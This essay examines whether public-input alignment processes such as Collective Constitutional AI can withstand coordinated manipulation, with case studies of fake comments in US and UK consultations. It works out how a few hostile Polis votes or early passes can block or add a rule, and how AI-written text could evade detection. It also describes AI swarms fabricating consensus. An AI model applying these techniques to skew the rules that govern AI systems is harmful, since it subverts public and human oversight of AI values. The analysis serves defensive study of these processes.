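# Can democratic alignment processes for AI resist coordinated manipulation by foreign actors?

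## How the public's values reach an AI system and how outsiders could interfere

A democratic alignment process collects the public's views on how an AI system should behave and uses them in the system's rules, training or evaluation. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, and these processes are one way to decide whose intentions count. In the best-known case, Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic trained a model on rules that about a thousand Americans had voted on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since asked a similar number of people in 19 countries to judge how its models should respond.

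A chatbot that discusses politics should perhaps take a side on some questions and lay out the competing views on others. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) notes that the difficulty of this choice has led some developers to seek public input. The results often go into a document. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, meaning a written list of principles used to train an AI model's behaviour, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers, the paid raters whose preferences shape a model under the older method. That openness also helps an outsider who wants to change a rule, because they can target its exact wording.

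### The path of one opinion

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) splits the process into stages: choosing participants, eliciting their input, turning it into usable principles, training the model and evaluating it. OpenAI's exercise lets us follow a single opinion through most of these stages.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that staff had chosen, and explained the rankings. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One prompt was about whether universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria for answering it included using research from other countries that have tried something similar and briefly explaining how and why the idea arose.

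According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), language models then removed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant entries, which left an average prompt with about fifteen criteria. For a shorter version, models and human reviewers merged overlapping criteria and kept up to four highly rated, compatible ones per prompt. On basic income, the short version kept the wish for foreign evidence as part of a broader criterion about pilots and academic studies, but dropped the wish for a history of the idea. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool.

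The short list can be used to score a model's answer by the share of the criteria it meets. A researcher read the rankings and explanations and drafted changes to the Model Spec, and a reasoning model did much the same automatically. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. A participant's view may therefore reach a model as a rule or as part of its evaluation score, usually after staff and software have reworded it. Someone who wants to interfere could try to join the participants or influence the material that the staff and software work from.

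### Open sites, recruited panels and user ratings

Outsiders can interfere most easily through a site that anyone can join. Many of these sites run on Polis, open-source software that shows visitors short statements one at a time, lets them vote agree, disagree or pass, and lets them add their own statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with nearly 6.9 million votes in total. Even without an attack, the convener, the organisation that runs the conversation, has a great deal of control over the output. It writes the opening statements, decides how strictly to moderate new ones, chooses whether people must sign in, and effectively decides who hears about the conversation. The software also shapes the output, because it can report only two to five opinion groups.

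A recruited panel is harder to infiltrate. The organiser or a survey company picks the participants, usually from people who signed up for paid surveys and more rarely by sortition, a random draw from the whole population. An attacker has to be in the pool before selection starts. But panels are small, so each member counts for more. Fifty planted members would have made up 5% of OpenAI's thousand participants, but about 0.15% of the 33,547 in the largest conversation in Gelauff's data, which the German left-wing movement Aufstehen held in 2018.

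User ratings and feedback are the remaining route. People press a thumbs-up button, pick the better of two answers or fill in a form, and the developer may use the results to train a model or rank it against others. Each response has little effect alone, but many together can matter. For their full list of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen times as many raters only double its weight. They applied this formula to recruited participants, not to users in general. It reduces the influence of a large group but doesn't remove it, because a group that all votes 10 also raises the average.

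These routes can be combined. Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, had a recruited sample of people vote on a modified version of Polis. The choice of voting software is separate from the rule for who may vote, and the rule probably matters more for security.

### Flooding, brigading and steering

In a hypothetical case, a company opens a public website to ask how its chatbot should describe a disputed island, and a government with a claim to the island takes an interest.

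Flooding means submitting so many entries that they outnumber the genuine ones or keep moderators from processing the genuine ones. The government's contractors post 40,000 slightly different statements over a weekend, and three moderators have to find the 600 that real visitors wrote.

Brigading means sending a coordinated group of real or fake participants to vote or rate in one direction. For example, the owner of a patriotic chat channel might post a link to the vote and ask 5,000 members to choose "disagree" on a single statement, that the islanders govern themselves.

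Steering means changing the outcome without outnumbering the other participants. For example, ten people could arrive in the first hour and write most of the early statements, all about the importance of staying neutral. Later visitors would vote in good faith but rarely see the question of self-government stated directly.

Flooding is the easiest of these to notice, but noticing it helps little if nobody can sort through the statements. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) report in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that moderating such sites and removing near-duplicate statements already takes significant human labour. Steering is difficult to handle because every act involved may be legitimate. Gelauff found that participants had access to less than half of the statements in a conversation, so the choice of which statements they see has real influence. Speed also matters,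 since 26% of the responses in the Aufstehen conversation came in the first 24 hours.

### Accounts, people and arguments

An attacker can use fake accounts, real people it has paid or mobilised, or planted arguments. These cost different amounts, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

Influence operations used to run fake accounts with either crude automation or a large staff. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes among automated botnets, synthetic personas that human operators largely direct, and swarms, in which many AI agents maintain their identities, share information and adapt with some autonomy. Swarms reduce the need for human operators and therefore the wage bill. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect swarms to infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus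 efficiently, but say their ultimate impact is "not predetermined". This forecast is about capability and does not document an attack on any alignment process.

A foreign actor can pay real citizens to vote as it asks. Each costs more than a fake account, but they pass every identity check, including a limit of one account per person, because they use their own identities. The voting site would have to look for signs of coordination, such as hundreds of identical voting records, and these are hard to distinguish from those of an honest campaign by people who agree with each other.

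Planting arguments takes few accounts, real or fake. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) simulated a poll in which every voter was authenticated, so there could be no fake accounts. Before voting, each simulated voter saw a short list of the most endorsed arguments on each side. Coverage, the share of all distinct reasons given so far that appeared on the list, collapsed under a coordinated flood of arguments despite the authentication. The poll held up markedly better when the ranking formula weighted each link between two arguments by the number of voters on that side who had drawn it, instead of counting all links equally.

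*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) also assumes that nobody votes twice or forges an endorsement, and it lets attackers control up to a quarter of the electorate. The attackers can still choose what they write, which popular arguments they attach their own to, and when they act. Both studies are simulations, and neither estimates how often anyone would try this on a real site, but they do show that verifying every participant is not enough to rule out manipulation.

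### The Sybil attack and Douceur's result

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants by controlling many accounts. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system without a trusted authority to vouch for identities is always open to fake ones, except under conditions that are unrealistic for large systems.

Douceur wrote about networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another. A computer in such a network receives messages but cannot observe the machines that sent them. Douceur argued that two unknown senders can directly prove they are separate machines only by performing a task that one machine could not do alone.

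Suppose a voting site requires anyone opening an account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. An attacker with the computing power of a thousand laptops can get a thousand accounts in that hour. Unless the puzzles for all accounts must be solved at the same time, even one laptop can get a new account every hour indefinitely. If the site instead requires three existing members to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to vouch for any number of others.

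Those failures show what is needed to keep fake identities out. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must check all the identities at the same time, and, if members can vouch for one another, the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of bad actors in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions were neither justifiable as assumptions nor practical as requirements. That seems right for a public website, where a state agency has far more resources than a retired teacher.

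The result leaves a trusted authority as the remaining defense, and sites often depend on one without acknowledging it. Douceur's example was a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates them. A later change in how addresses worked could undermine the system. A consultation that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies, and is protected only to the extent that they are reluctant to sell numbers in bulk.

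An explicit authority would have to make sure that each person gets exactly one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice, somebody has to do it by hand or face to face, which is costly, and the authority must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to one unique human without necessarily revealing who that person is. Even if it worked perfectly, it would address only the problem of fake accounts.

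### Why a foreign state might bother, and why it might not

Foreign actors have reason to interfere because one set of rules can shape a model that very many people use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and Summerfield and colleagues argue that even weak biases in widely used models could significantly shift political beliefs across a population. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) calls documents of this kind alignment's "highest-leverage point". It also describes the US government's intense new interest in models' values, which it has pursued through executive orders and procurement rules. Other governments may think those values worth influencing covertly. When OpenAI's participants disagreed with the existing Model Spec, their disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, including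 political content, which a foreign ministry would target first.

The argument against such an attack being worthwhile is that it would only influence suggestions, which the company can reject. Anthropic's constitution, which the company wrote, is the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI's reviewers rejected some of what the panel wanted, and the company says it is less likely to change rules that stand higher in its hierarchy. The panel also agreed with the Spec's existing rules about 80% of the time, which limited the disagreement an attacker could exploit. After the editing and review, an attacker would struggle to tell whether its spending had changed the model. It could spend less by using the same accounts to post directly on social media, where no staff member rewrites the posts before the audience sees them, or to target an official consultation or an election.

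Neither case is obviously stronger, and which one is depends on how much power the process has. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. If such an assembly could bind developers, the public would gain real authority, but an attacker would no longer have to get past a company's veto.

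### Five facts about any attack

To judge what an episode shows about foreign manipulation, we need to know who attacked, what route they took, what resources they used, what changed as a result, and how the attack was detected.

The attacker is often unknown. Gelauff left two Polis conversations out of the analysis because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, but odd votes alone don't identify a culprit, since a teenager and an intelligence service can leave similar traces. The route of an attack shows which defence it tested. Cost matters because fewer governments can pay a thousand citizens than can run a script. The effect of an attack also matters, since fifty fake entries that alter a rule do more than a million that staff delete before anyone counts them. If a journalist discovered the attack two years later, rather than a safeguard catching it at the time, there may well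 be others that nobody has found. Simulations can help with the route and the likely effect, but they cannot show that any state has tried such an attack.

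## Collective Constitutional AI, a model trained on rules the public voted on

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They then trained a small language model on the resulting rules. Huang and colleagues believe it was the first language model tuned on rules collected from the public.

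Anthropic built the model for research, at about the size of Claude Instant, its lightweight model of the time. It continued to write the constitution for its products itself, though it borrowed one principle from the results, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. Because the team published the votes, its code and a list of its own judgement calls, we can still work out fairly closely what an attacker would have needed to change the rules.

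### Finding participants and collecting statements

The team considered recruiting participants through social media advertisements, opinion pieces, its own contacts, or AI affinity groups whose members would invite others. Some of these routes would have let strangers volunteer. The team instead used the survey company PureSpectrum, which supplied 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region.

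Each participant had ticked generative AI on two lists, one of topics they had recently discussed with friends or family and one of subjects they had read about in the news. Huang and colleagues added these questions because people in the pilot runs had submitted confused, off-topic text. The questions would have done little to stop an attacker, who could tick the same boxes.

Participants then went to a modified version of Polis, which the team had started with 21 statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated these alone, following criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance, and 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and requests that no constitution could satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal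 activity. Where it could, it reworded a statement instead of deleting it, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

### How Polis turns votes into groups and scores

Polis infers which side people are on from their votes, rather than asking them, using a method its developers have published. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average of the votes that statement received. It leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

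Principal components analysis, a standard technique, then finds the two directions in which the voting records differ most and uses them as the axes of a map, so people who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering divides the map into groups. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and picks the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups, which was two in the Anthropic experiment.

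To rank the statements, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus. For each group, they estimated the chance that a member would agree with the statement, which is roughly the share of the group's votes on it that were "agree". They then multiplied these shares together:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

Suppose 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement, but only 20% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 87.5%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The formula keeps a large group from overruling a small one. But it doesn't account for group size, so a small group of fake accounts would get the same veto as a small group of real people.

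A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because both add to the number of votes but not to the number of agreements. To correct for statements with few votes, Polis adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes before dividing, so a statement with no votes starts at one half in each group.

### From the ranking to a trained model

The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To decide how many to keep, the team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and went down the ranking until it had the same number, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The median was just below the cut-off, so a fair number of statements probably made it or missed it by a small margin.

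Three people then merged statements that made the same point, and the team reworded the results as instructions for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Constitutional AI uses a grader model to choose which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the model in training learns from these choices.

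Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half the ideas overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles describe behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. People who compared the two models' answers saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, most clearly on disability and physical appearance. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage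 points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum than the standard model's were. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model declining to answer more often.

Some individual replies differed much more. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was not, while the standard model replied that it had no view on such claims. Asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to a single principle, "Choose the response that is least scary." They wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Still, the example suggests that one principle can change what a model will do, which would give an attacker a reason to target it.

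### What it costs to block a rule or add one

This example uses invented votes and the experiment's real cut-off. Suppose 60 people in each of two groups have voted on a statement. The total of 120 votes is realistic, since the experiment's 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 each. If 54 people in the first group and 51 in the second agree, the statement scores 0.765, which is enough for it to be included.

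| Situation | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular statement, no attack | 54 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 0.765 | Yes |
| Four hostile "disagree" votes in the second group | 54 of 60 | 51 of 64 | 0.717 | No |
| Hostile accounts form a third group, 5% of which agrees | 54 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 0.038 | No |
| Less popular statement, no attack | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 0.490 | No |
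| Less popular statement, 61 extra "agree" votes in each group | 103 of 121 | 103 of 121 | 0.725 | Yes |

An attacker needs four votes to block the popular statement and 122 to add the less popular one, which 70% of each group already supports. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% agreement to pass, so it takes nearly six votes in favour to offset each vote against. Polis's correction for small numbers would widen the gap, with two hostile votes enough to block the first statement and 130 extra votes, 65 in each group, needed to add the second.

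These figures apply only if the hostile accounts are placed in the intended group, no moderator intervenes and the cut-off stays the same.

To land in the second group, an account has to vote as that group's members do on most other statements. This takes some care, but Polis can display the groups and the statements that best separate them while voting is still open, so an attacker could copy the pattern. Forming a third group takes less skill, since the accounts only need to vote like each other and unlike everyone else, but it would be much easier to notice and works only if three groups fit the votes better than two.

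Blocking a statement would have lowered the cut-off slightly, because the team kept going down the list until it had 95 ideas and would have moved on to the next statement. This wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wanted to remove a rule. But an attacker who pushed down dozens of statements at once could make it easier for a statement it favoured to be included.

Blocking a statement gets harder as support for it rises. If 59 of 60 people in each group agree, an attacker needs 21 hostile votes in one group to block it. Participants also tend to express a popular idea several times. Huang and colleagues list 13 overlapping statements about facts, honesty and reliability, and an attacker who wanted to keep honesty out of the constitution would have had to block nearly all of them. The hostile accounts must also see the statement. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275,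 so if Polis had shown them evenly, an attacker would have needed about thirty planted participants, each voting on an average number of statements, to get four votes on a particular one. Four who voted on all 275 would also have been enough.

An attacker needs few accounts to add a rule that few genuine voters have seen. With Polis's correction, a statement with five "agree" votes from each group and no other votes scores 0.73. An attacker could submit a statement shortly before voting closes, have ten accounts approve it, and clear the cut-off before anyone else could object. A convener can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes.

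A successful block keeps a subject out of the constitution, but a foreign government may often not need to interfere, because the formula already seems to leave out much of what Americans argue about. One of the team's own opening statements was that the AI should act in support of democracy. It has no close counterpart among the final 75 principles, and neither do the opening statements about free speech and marginalised communities. Two others, one putting the common good above individual liberty and one the reverse, failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

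### Which statements people see

An attacker can also reduce a statement's audience. Polis chooses the next statement for each participant by a weighted lottery, and the weight is:

[(share who agree) × (1 − share who pass) × (1 + extremity) × novelty]²

Extremity is a statement's distance from the centre of the map, which is large when it separates the groups well. Novelty is 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in. *Comment Routing*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains that passes are penalised because a statement many people skip may be unclear or irrelevant. A good statement in technical language may also be penalised.

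Gelauff points out that the formula heavily favors agreement over disagreement. A statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of an equally extreme one that everyone disagreed with after ten votes, and 961 times the weight after thirty. Early passes reduce a statement's weight even more than disagreements do. By the same formula, five passes leave a new statement with 1/1,296 of the weight that five agreements would have given it, if extremity is equal. So five accounts that arrive first and pass on whatever they dislike could hide it from most later visitors, and their passes would look less suspicious than disagreements.

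This would have worked only at certain times. Gelauff found that Polis gave every statement the same chance until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Anthropic ran its experiment between those periods, so its version of Polis probably used the weights.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements get more views and votes, which gives an advantage to whoever writes them. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that their 21 opening statements made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 21 are in the final constitution, alone or merged with others, including the rules against threatening people and endorsing torture. Participants might well have proposed such uncontroversial rules themselves. But if the head start did help, it would also help an outsider who submitted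 statements early.

### Identity and moderation on an open Polis site

PureSpectrum controlled who could take part in the experiment, but an ordinary Polis conversation often has no such control. In Gelauff's data, each participant is a browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, so someone who clears it may be counted as a new participant. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, where voting is anonymous, someone using private browser windows can vote an unlimited number of times. Requiring a Facebook or Twitter login only limits how fast a person can create fake accounts. Conveners who want more protection can send each invited person a single-use link or put the conversation behind their own site's login.

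The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* describes many of the ways to manipulate Polis as "trivial to detect in the underlying data", and withholds the details to avoid helping attackers. That claim is plausible for a script that casts hundreds of identical votes in ten minutes, but less so for four accounts that vote like everyone else in their group except on one statement. The page also describes a large turnout from one opinion camp as valuable information. This makes sense for a map of opinion, but it means that a brigade of real people would not count as gaming.

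Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because of doubtful votes, but we can infer little from this about how common manipulation is. The exported files contain a time, voter number, statement and value for each vote. This is enough to spot a strange burst of activity, but not to detect a careful attacker or identify the country they work from.

Moderation helps with planted statements. Under Polis's strict setting, nobody sees a new statement until a moderator approves it. Under the permissive setting, it appears at once and a moderator can remove it later. In Gelauff's main sample, 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy (about half) used the strict setting, compared with 37% in the wider collection. When moderators act late, people have often voted already. The data contain 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected, and 89% of these were real choices rather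 than the automatic "agree" that Polis records for a statement's author. Even the strict setting doesn't stop hostile votes on approved statements, so the four-vote block in the example would still count.

The groups are also difficult to check afterwards. Polis updates them continuously, starting each time from the previous result, and the export doesn't preserve the intermediate steps. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. The number of groups affects group-aware consensus, which multiplies together a statement's support in each group. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.66 with four, even if no votes change. Gelauff advises conveners to clean the data and redo the analysis once voting has closed. They could also remove suspicious accounts then and see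 which results change.

### What protected the experiment, and the price

The published accounts of the 2023 experiment contain no evidence of an attack, so its defences went untested. Closed recruitment would have been the main obstacle to an attacker, though fraudulent respondents do get into survey panels.

Human editing was the other protection. Merging duplicates makes flooding less effective, because a hundred versions of one demand become a single principle. Anyone reading the list would also have noticed a rule about a disputed island among the rules about kindness and honesty. They would have been much less likely to notice a missing rule. A statement that scored 0.717 drops out, and nothing distinguishes it from a statement the public really didn't want. Editing therefore protects better against additions than against blocking. Blocking is also the easier attack, and the voting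 formula gave no protection against it.

The drawback is that staff gain a great deal of discretion. One organisation's moderators cut the list by three quarters before anyone ranked it. The team based the cut-off for the public's rules on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. It also debated whether to remove duplicates, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion better, and admitted afterwards that it wasn't sure it had chosen correctly. Small and colleagues accept that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators". A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to mislead or recruit a moderator than to place thirty people in a survey panel. The team published the data from before and after processing, which at least lets outsiders look for such interference.

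In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said it hoped developers of large models would adopt similar processes. CIP's *Community Models* reports on its own smaller follow-up, in which three communities wrote constitutions and deployed models based on them, though the members often didn't use the models much.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have put its models' rules to an open vote since. OpenAI recruited its panel, as Anthropic had, but gave the members even less influence over one another. It did not show the criteria they wrote to anyone else, so only its author rated each new criterion. This prevents a coordinated group from voting the public's proposals up or down, but it also prevents participants from supporting one another's good ideas. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that employees of the AI companies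 still write most of these constitutions, with some outside consultation. According to a research agenda on the legal site Lawfare, no inclusive and representative process for contesting them exists yet.

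## Fake comments in US and UK government consultations

There is no known attack on Collective Constitutional AI, but people have flooded government consultations with fake comments more than once. Governments often ask for comments on a proposed rule through a web form that anyone can fill in, so these consultations are a fair guide to what an open alignment process might face. The two best-documented cases are a US consultation on internet regulation in 2017 and a UK consultation on smoking and vaping in 2023. Investigators traced most of the fake comments in the US case to an industry campaign and a teenager, but nobody has traced those in the UK case. No investigator has tied either case to a foreign state.

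### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps, and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021 the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

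Almost all the fake comments came from three sources. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. The office did not identify who sent another 1.6 million that also favoured keeping the rules. The teenager's total was close to the industry group's, so the number of fake comments is a poor guide to the resources behind them.

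The industry campaign was supposed to find real supporters, and it relied on lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. In one case, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, Broadband for America's order passed through a political consultancy and a second company to a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its online advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments sent in their names, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen and dumped online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC consultation a year earlier.

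The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though it said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other lead generators, together responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. With so many subcontractors, the client may not know whether the supporters it paid for exist, and the subcontractors may not know who the client is. That would help a foreign government hide its involvement.

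Within days, it was clear that many of the comments were fake. By mid-May 2017, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett had found 440,000 copies of one comment, almost 40% of everything filed so far, according to *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules* (Pressman, 2017). Reporters from The Verge contacted the supposed commenters, and one replied, "I have no idea where that came from" (Fortune, 2017). The Pew Research Center later found nearly 17,000 comments submitted under the name "Net Neutrality".

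Finding out who was responsible for the fake comments took four years. Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general when the comments were filed, complained that the FCC would not cooperate. The agency called his facts "completely inaccurate" and said it didn't have the resources to investigate every comment. A federal judge eventually ordered the FCC to release the commenters' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), time stamps and browser details, MediaPost reported. The attorney general's office got its evidence about the broadband industry's aims from internal documents, and could not have got it by analyzing the comments.

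### The Russian email addresses

Some of the comments had Russian email addresses. Broadband for America released an analysis by the data firm Emprata that attributed 1.74 million comments to addresses outside the US, including 444,938 in Russia and nearly as many in Germany (Shields, 2017, *Net-neutrality comments fishy*). All but 25 of the comments from those two countries opposed the repeal.

In December 2018 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, mentioned "the half-million comments submitted from Russian e-mail addresses" in a statement about the dispute. Several news outlets then reported that Pai had confirmed Russian interference. Techdirt's *Contrary To Media Claims, There's No Evidence Russia Was Behind Fake Net Neutrality Comments* (2018) pointed out that he had not.

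Senders typed their email addresses into a form, and the FCC's website did very little to check them, so a person or script in Ohio could have entered half a million Russian addresses as easily as American ones. Emprata's chief executive told Shields that the data gave no way to determine where the comments came from. The nearly equal number of German addresses makes a Russian operation look less likely, and would be consistent with a script that picked from a list of foreign email providers.

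The 1.6 million comments whose source the attorney general did not identify may overlap with those Emprata found with foreign addresses, since many of them gave mailing addresses outside the US. Russia could have sent them, but so could an activist, a prankster or an opponent of the rules trying to make supporters look dishonest. To tell these apart, investigators would need evidence that is harder to fake than an address, such as payment records or server logs. Until someone produces it, these comments should be classed as an unattributed attack rather than a foreign one.

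### Ninety thousand ticked boxes about vapes

The UK consultation ran for eight weeks from 12 October 2023. It covered a proposed ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, and limits on vapes, including disposable ones. In *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the Department of Health and Social Care reported that it had received 118,756 responses, rejected 90,835 as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

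Two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, published a study of the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes it as the first peer-reviewed study to document large-scale bot interference in an official public health consultation. Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the rejected responses contained.

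According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, all but two of the 90,835 bot responses answered only three questions, and none included written text. More than 99.9% disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes, and nearly all listed social media as how the respondent had heard about the consultation. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without the bot responses, 79.6% supported them.

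The department based its verdict partly on the many duplicate responses that had arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. It also said the data was incompatible with the way a person moves through the form. Some responses may, for example, have left blank a compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry. A person could not have submitted the form without answering it, but a script that sent data straight to the server perhaps could. The department has not said whether it found such responses.

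Nobody outside the department has been able to check its classification. The department refused to release the technical data, citing Freedom of Information Act exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It may have cited national security only to keep its detection methods secret, so the exemption isn't evidence of a foreign sender. Still, the pattern Maani and Gilmore describe would be very hard to explain as the work of 90,000 separate people.

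The culprit is unknown. Maani and Gilmore write that the information doesn't allow them to attribute "source, intent or commercial sponsorship", but they consider the pattern consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns. That fits less well with a figure in the government's report, which says 64% of the respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry and answered the question wanted restrictions on disposable vapes. The makers and sellers of those vapes had a more obvious motive, but the department didn't ask respondents about links to them.

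The role of AI is also uncertain. The Guardian described the responses as coming from AI bots, while the study calls them only bots or automated responses. The task did not require AI, because a short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times.

### Whether the floods changed the decisions

The flood of fake responses to the UK consultation did not stop the ban on disposable vapes. The department removed them before analysing the rest. Ministers called the case for the ban "finely balanced" and based it mainly on environmental damage and on the low price and convenience that attracted children.

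The UK government still cited the numbers when it announced the ban, pointing to "overwhelming support", with nearly 70% of respondents in favour. If the bot responses had gone undetected, ministers would have had to explain why they were introducing a ban that four out of five respondents appeared to oppose. They might have done it anyway, but the consultation result would have helped their opponents instead.

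The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, as the broadband industry wanted, but probably not because of the fake comments. Pai had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and his party had a majority on the commission. The agency said it was relying on facts and law, and that commenting was "not an opinion poll". The fake comments were also split almost evenly, with about 9.3 million for keeping the rules and 8.5 million for repeal. Among comments that appeared only once, Emprata counted 1.5 million for keeping the rules and 23,000 for repealing them. The commission repealed the rules despite that margin, so form letters probably didn't sway it either.

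According to the industry's own documents, the campaign was meant to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" by creating an appearance of grassroots support. It may have helped him defend a decision he had already made, but nobody can show that the decision depended on it.

The flood also gave people a reason to dismiss the genuine comments. An FCC spokesman told Shields that the most suspicious activity came from supporters of the rules. Tim Karr of Free Press, which wanted to keep the rules, complained that the appearance of impropriety gave Pai "an excuse to reject the comments process". An attacker could exploit this by flooding a consultation with fake comments supporting a view it opposes, crudely enough that officials notice and distrust everyone who holds that view. There is no evidence that this happened in 2017. Detecting the flood wouldn't be enough to stop such an attack, because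 the attacker wants it to be detected. Officials would also have to separate the real supporters from the fake ones.

### What AI-written text takes away from the detector

Both floods of comments were easy to spot because the people behind them had saved effort by copying text, which also made the comments easier to check. Once reporters found that several people named as authors of one comment had never seen it, they had good reason to doubt all 440,000 copies. If every comment had been worded differently, reporters would have had to investigate each one separately.

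A language model can word each comment differently. The security blog Schneier on Security warned in 2021 that the FCC scheme was discovered because it was crude, and that AI could produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. The table shows which warning signs this would remove.

| Warning sign | Seen in | Can varied AI text remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | US, 2017 | Yes |
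| Empty comment boxes | UK, 2023 | Yes |
| Data that the form wouldn't accept from a person | UK, 2023 | No, but a better script can |
| Many responses in a short time from few IP addresses | UK, 2023 | No, but the sender can slow down and rent more connections |
| Named authors who deny writing the comment | US, 2017 | No, but the sender can use invented people or get real people's consent |

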